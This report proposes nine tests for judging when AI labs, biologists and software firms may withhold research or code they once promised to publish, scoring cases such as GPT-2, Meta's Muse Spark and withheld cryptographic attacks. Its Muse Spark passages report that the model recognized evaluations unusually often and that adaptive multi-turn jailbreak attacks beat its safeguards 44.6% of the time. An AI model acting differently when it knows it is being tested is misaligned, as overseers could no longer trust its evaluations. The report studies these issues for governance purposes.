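The rules about who has to prove the danger, what they must disclose and when they must stop apply well to openness commitments, even though such a commitment is not a human right and a laboratory has no legislature to review its decisions. The experts also ruled out measures taken merely from "an apprehension of potential danger". That standard is too strict for decisions about publication, for the same reason as the similar standard in the Danube case.

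Some rights stay in force in every emergency. The UN committee explained that a few of them, such as the right not to be jailed for failing to fulfil a contract, are protected this way because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. Similarly, an organization may have to withhold what it found, but it almost never has to hide that it withheld something.

### Nine tests

The nine tests below are original to this report. They adapt the emergency rules to the cases in AI, biology and cryptography. No court or standards body has adopted them.

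1. The trigger is new and specific, or the organization announced it beforehand. Outsiders need the date of the finding, a description of the harm, and any earlier policy that named this kind of danger. It counts against an organization if it knew of the danger when it made the commitment, or if it cites a general trend. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet, the company's chief executive, cited AI's growing skill at finding flaws and a 27-year-old vulnerability in the BSD operating system, but no flaw that AI had found in Cal.com's own code. The news site It's FOSS pointed out that the old flaw was in OpenBSD, an open-source project, and that it has since been fixed. The example therefore helps the defenders of open code as much as it helps Cal.com.

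2. What the organization withholds matches what is dangerous. Outsiders need a list of the withheld items with a reason for each, just as a state must justify every emergency measure and not only the emergency. It counts against an organization if it withholds harmless material along with the dangerous part, or if the dangerous part stays in circulation. According to It's FOSS, the code that ran Cal.com's service had drifted away from the public code before the closure, and the company had rewritten its login and data handling. The more the two versions differed, the less the public code could help an attacker, and the less safety Cal.com gained by closing it.

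3. The organization restricts its own profitable use of the same thing. Outsiders need to know what it sells, to whom, with which safeguards, and how much business it has turned down. It counts against a company if it widens access for paying customers while telling everyone else that the material is too dangerous. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI promised safeguards to stop both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Restricting a product is better evidence of concern than withholding a paper, because it can lose the company customers.

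4. The organization treats equal hazards alike. Outsiders need its record of other decisions, above all those in which secrecy would not have paid. It counts against an organization if it finds danger only in its valuable work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic also published its lattice attack, which threatened nobody, and withheld only weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. That is a consistent line across three decisions.

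5. The organization tried milder measures or can show that they would fail. Outsiders need to know which alternatives it considered and what happened when it tried them. It counts against an organization if it went straight to closure without discussing delay, redaction or vetted access. It does not have to test a milder measure in public if that would release the hazard. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss privately to see what an attacker could do with the weights, and another developer could use the same experiment to show that safeguards on a downloadable model would not hold.

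6. Someone independent has seen the evidence. Outsiders need the reviewers' names, the question they answered, what they saw, who chose them, and whether they were free to disagree in public. It counts against an organization if the reviewers examined something else. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes independent tests by Apollo Research, which found that Muse Spark recognized it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had tested before. That is worth knowing, but it says little about the chemical and biological danger on which the case for closing the model rested.

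7. There is a date or a condition for reopening. Outsiders need one that they can check for themselves, and the name of whoever has to decide. A bare hope of reopening counts against an organization, and so does a condition that may never be met. Google's team set no date for releasing its circuits, although Babbush and Neven mention that Google aims to finish its own move to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. The team could have promised to reconsider then. Outsiders should also check how much comes back. Meta released Muse Spark's weights in October under a licence that lets "many developers" use the model for free, which suggests that some still cannot.

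8. People who relied on the commitment get notice and help. Outsiders need the date of the first warning and a description of what each group lost and received. It counts against an organization if it ends a long-standing practice overnight without an urgent reason. Cal.com left a free version, Cal.diy, for people who run the software themselves, and supplied setup instructions. But AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift* reports that they use it at their own risk, which is little comfort to a business that had built on the commercial edition.

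9. Private and public reasons agree. Outsiders need emails, court records, accounts by former staff, or statements to investors, and these usually arrive years late. It counts against a company if it tells investors that secrecy protects its lead and tells the public that secrecy protects them. Months after Google withheld its circuits, Gidney described an internal debate about the same danger that the paper had cited. Cal.com's record is less tidy. Pumfleet hoped to return to open source one day, but posted on LinkedIn a day after the announcement that "Open source is dead", as FOSS Force reported. One post is weak evidence, though it makes the hope less convincing.

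### Eight reversals compared

In the table, "Yes" means the public evidence mostly favours the organization, and "No" means it mostly counts against the organization. "Unknown" means outsiders have too little evidence to judge, and a dash means the test does not apply. The H5N1 column covers the December 2011 advice to redact the papers, and the NIH column covers the 2008 restriction.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Muse Spark | Cal.com | H5N1 papers | NIH data | Google's circuits | December 2026 findings |
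|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New, specific or announced trigger | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Withholding matches the danger | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unknown |
| 3. Own profitable use restricted | – | No | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| 4. Equal hazards treated alike | Unknown | No | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly |
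| 5. Milder measures tried | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| 6. Independent review | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Date or condition for reopening | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Notice and help | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 9. Private and public reasons agree | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

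OpenAI gets "No" for treating equal hazards alike because it published the size of GPT-3 and later of gpt-oss, but kept GPT-4's size secret. Google gets only "Partly" for its trigger because its team had published similar improvements before, and had mostly just changed its view of how soon somebody might build a large quantum computer. The H5N1 researchers had no product to restrict, but they paused experiments that mattered to their careers, which is roughly equivalent. For the December findings, Anthropic has a good record of treating equal hazards alike, while OpenAI's record is unknown.

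Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the tests differ in importance and "Unknown" doesn't mean "No". GPT-4, Cal.com and the December findings have no "Yes" marks, but for different reasons. OpenAI fails five tests on GPT-4. Most of Cal.com's marks fall between "Yes" and "No". The main problem with the December findings is that outsiders know so little about them.

The results are most uneven in the seventh row. OpenAI promised in February 2019 to reconsider its GPT-2 decision within six months and did so, but none of the other organizations made a promise that outsiders could hold it to. A review date is also one of the easiest things on the list to provide, and it reveals almost nothing about the hazard.

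### Two rows open to dispute

Readers could reasonably disagree most about the second and third rows.

The answer in the second row depends on whether "the danger" means the material's total danger or only its marginal risk. Muse Spark could get a "Yes" for total danger, because its safeguards worked only while Meta controlled the model, which made the weights the right thing to withhold. If only marginal risk counts, the answer could be "No", since an open model already available to download did almost as well on Meta's own weapons tests. "Partly" is a compromise, and it would become "No" if independent testers confirmed that the open model gave attackers just as much help.

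The same dispute affects the H5N1 papers and Google's circuits. Both get "Yes" because the redactions removed the dangerous details and kept the warning. But a skilled reader could probably have filled the gaps in the H5N1 papers, and one did fill the gap in Google's. Someone who counts a redaction only if it keeps the details secret would rate both lower.

The third row is harder to judge because it depends on whether selling supervised access counts as restraint. Meta's chatbot refused nearly all harmful biology requests, and Meta watched for persistent misuse. If accepting these limits on its own product counts as restraint, Meta deserves a "Yes".

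But the safeguards often failed in Meta's own tests. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tests covered prohibited content in general, not weapons in particular, so they don't show that the chatbot would have helped a terrorist. In July, while the weights were still closed, Meta gave outside developers access to version 1.1, which could use software tools. A sceptic could fairly say that Meta was expanding the market for a model whose weights it considered too dangerous to release.

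Meta gets "Partly" because it limited what customers could do with the model and then made it available to more of them. Evidence that Meta had turned down business, such as by rejecting developers' applications or holding back a feature customers wanted, would settle the matter better than a refusal rate, because outsiders could see that Meta had given up business over its concern.

### Passing the tests without meaning it

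An organization that has read the nine tests can arrange to pass many of them. It can pick a friendly reviewer, set a reopening date and keep postponing it, or list alternatives it never seriously considered.

The United Nations committee complained that many notices of derogation under Article 4 were mere summaries and that some states had sent none. It sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while examining a state's routine report. It responded by monitoring states whether or not they give notice, and by demanding a new notice whenever a state extends an emergency. Outsiders can likewise count how often a laboratory extends a reversal and look for unannounced reversals.

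Outsiders should also give more weight to actions that cost the company money, because these are harder to fake. Turning away customers, or publishing harmless results that help a rival, is better evidence than a reopening date, which any company can write down for free. Outsiders should also compare the sacrifice with what the company gains from secrecy. A company that gives up $1 million in sales to protect a $100 million secret still comes out ahead, so the sacrifice proves very little about its motives.

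A sealed, dated record makes it harder for an organization to change its account of a decision later. When the organization decides to withhold something, it writes a full account that covers the evidence of harm, what attackers still lack, what it expects to gain from secrecy, which alternatives it rejected, who disagreed, and what would change its mind. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the account, as Babbush and colleagues did for their circuit, and releases the account itself years later.

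An organization could cheat by sealing several contradictory accounts and later opening the most flattering one, or by never opening any. A public register with one numbered entry for each decision would prevent the first. An independent custodian could prevent the second by holding a copy of each account, with instructions about when to open it.

A sealed account can still be wrong, because managers who have talked themselves into a high estimate of the danger will seal that estimate in good faith. But outsiders can use the record to compare the estimate with what happened. If a laboratory's estimates turn out to be far too high for its most profitable work and about right for everything else, outsiders will have found a bias they could not have detected from any single announcement.

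### When the evidence is itself dangerous

The best proof that withheld material is hazardous may be the material itself. Even a zero-knowledge proof can reveal some information. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that theirs revealed two facts about the circuit's design, though neither would have surprised a specialist. In biology, a convincing test result could tell an attacker which organism to work on.

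The public sometimes has to rely on reviewers who promise to keep what they see confidential. How much they need to see depends on the hazard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts two kinds of cryptographic attack. Anyone with the code can easily check a complete attack that runs in a few hours by watching it recover keys and forge signatures. An attack that only speeds up an existing method is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the statement that matters.

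Outsiders may be able to verify some secrets without being told them. If a company had a complete attack on a signature scheme, a reviewer could choose a message and the company could return it with a forged signature. The reviewer would then know that the attack works without learning how. If Anthropic and OpenAI have such attacks, they could demonstrate them to independent cryptographers in an afternoon. If the companies have found only theoretical speed-ups, the reviewers would have to read the mathematics.

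Every additional reader could leak the material. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a panel of 3 adds a risk of about 3%, while a meeting of 22 people, the number who read the flu papers in Geneva, adds about 20%. A small panel is usually better, so the choice of members is very important. The organization should not choose them itself. A scientific academy could keep a list of qualified people and draw names from it, leaving out anyone who would gain or lose from the decision.

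Reviewers should get working tools as well as documents, and be able to ask for more material. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits said the bugs in Google's proof could be found only because Google provided well-documented software and instructions. Reviewers also need permission to publish a verdict, even one as short as "the evidence supports withholding half of this", and any member who disagrees must be free to say so. Otherwise the organization can advertise a review without disclosing that its findings were unfavorable.

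### When there is no time for a review

A laboratory that finds something alarming two days before a paper is due cannot convene a panel before deciding to delay it. It can delay the paper briefly and have the decision reviewed afterward, because a short delay does little harm and so requires little proof.

Under the Siracusa Principles, a state in an emergency acts first, notifies the other parties at once, and then faces prompt and repeated review. A laboratory could likewise announce within a week that it has withheld something and get an independent verdict within two months. Meta published its detailed evidence on Muse Spark 20 days after the launch, so this schedule should be realistic for a large company. A small company such as Cal.com might need help from others in its field to find and pay reviewers.

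The rule also needs a consequence for missing the deadline. Project Zero publishes automatically, but that would be reckless for a pathogen's sequence. States that fail to give notice may lose their defences, and that penalty is a better model. If a laboratory misses its deadline, outsiders can stop giving its safety explanation any credit until a reviewer confirms it, while the material stays secret.

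Urgency also becomes a weaker reason for secrecy as time passes. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that they had made their discoveries "in recent months". They may have had good reason to tell only governments and a few companies at first, but they had time to arrange an independent review before the public heard about the problem.

### Motive, justification and the burden of proof

If an organization restricts its own sales, treats equal hazards alike and gives the same reasons in private as in public, that is mainly evidence about its motive. A close match between the secrecy and the danger, the failure of milder measures and an independent review are mainly evidence that the reversal was justified. The trigger can be evidence about both, because a specific new finding makes the hazard more credible and a policy announced in advance makes a pretext less likely.

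An organization that reverses an openness commitment still owes a reopening date and help for those who relied on the commitment. A well-meant and justified reversal can fail to meet these obligations, as the NIH's did when it set no date for reviewing its restriction.

Outsiders should look mainly at whether the reversal was justified when deciding whether to demand the material, and mainly at the organization's motive when deciding whether to believe it next time.

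The organization that made the commitment should carry the burden of proof, as a state does under the Siracusa Principles. The weight of that burden depends on how many people relied on the commitment, how severe the harm could be, and how much the organization gains from secrecy.

The probability of danger needed to justify a reversal depends on how many people relied on the commitment and how severe the harm would be. In the earlier example, withholding something harmless would lose 30 and withholding something dangerous would prevent 270 of harm, so the danger had to be at least 10% likely. If many people relied on the commitment and this raises the loss to 60, the threshold rises to about 18%. If the harm is also three times as severe, the threshold falls to about 7%.

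Private gain works differently. It doesn't make the material any safer, so it leaves those percentages alone, but it reduces how much the organization's word is worth. Suppose outsiders start out thinking that a danger is 5% likely, and the organization then cites safety. With the illustrative rates used earlier for how often organizations make such claims falsely, their belief changes as follows:

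| Who makes the claim | Belief in the danger | Enough at 10%? | Enough at 18%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organization that profits from closing | 8% | No | No |
| The same organization, with a reviewer who would stop three in four false claims | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| An organization that loses by closing | 50% | Yes | Yes |

A company that profits from secrecy needs an independent reviewer in cases where a public laboratory's word might be enough. But if the harm is severe enough to lower the requirement to 7%, even the company's unsupported claim would just meet it. Outsiders should therefore ask for separate evidence of how severe the harm could be.

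Meta bore a heavy burden of proof in April 2026 because many developers had built on its models and it had a great deal of money at stake. The deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, was worth $14.3 billion (The Next Web, 2026). Meta's biological findings justified a delay of a few months, but not an indefinite closure. Cal.com's burden was also fairly heavy, since it stood to gain from closing and the harm it feared was serious but not catastrophic. It offered little evidence specific to its own software.

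Anthropic and OpenAI had less to justify in December 2026. An attack on the cryptography that protects the internet could do enormous harm, and neither company had promised to publish one or could easily sell it. Outsiders can reasonably accept the secrecy for now. But both companies expect to finish protecting their own systems by mid-2027. If they still haven't named an algorithm, date or independent reviewer by then, they will need a better explanation than the one they gave in December.
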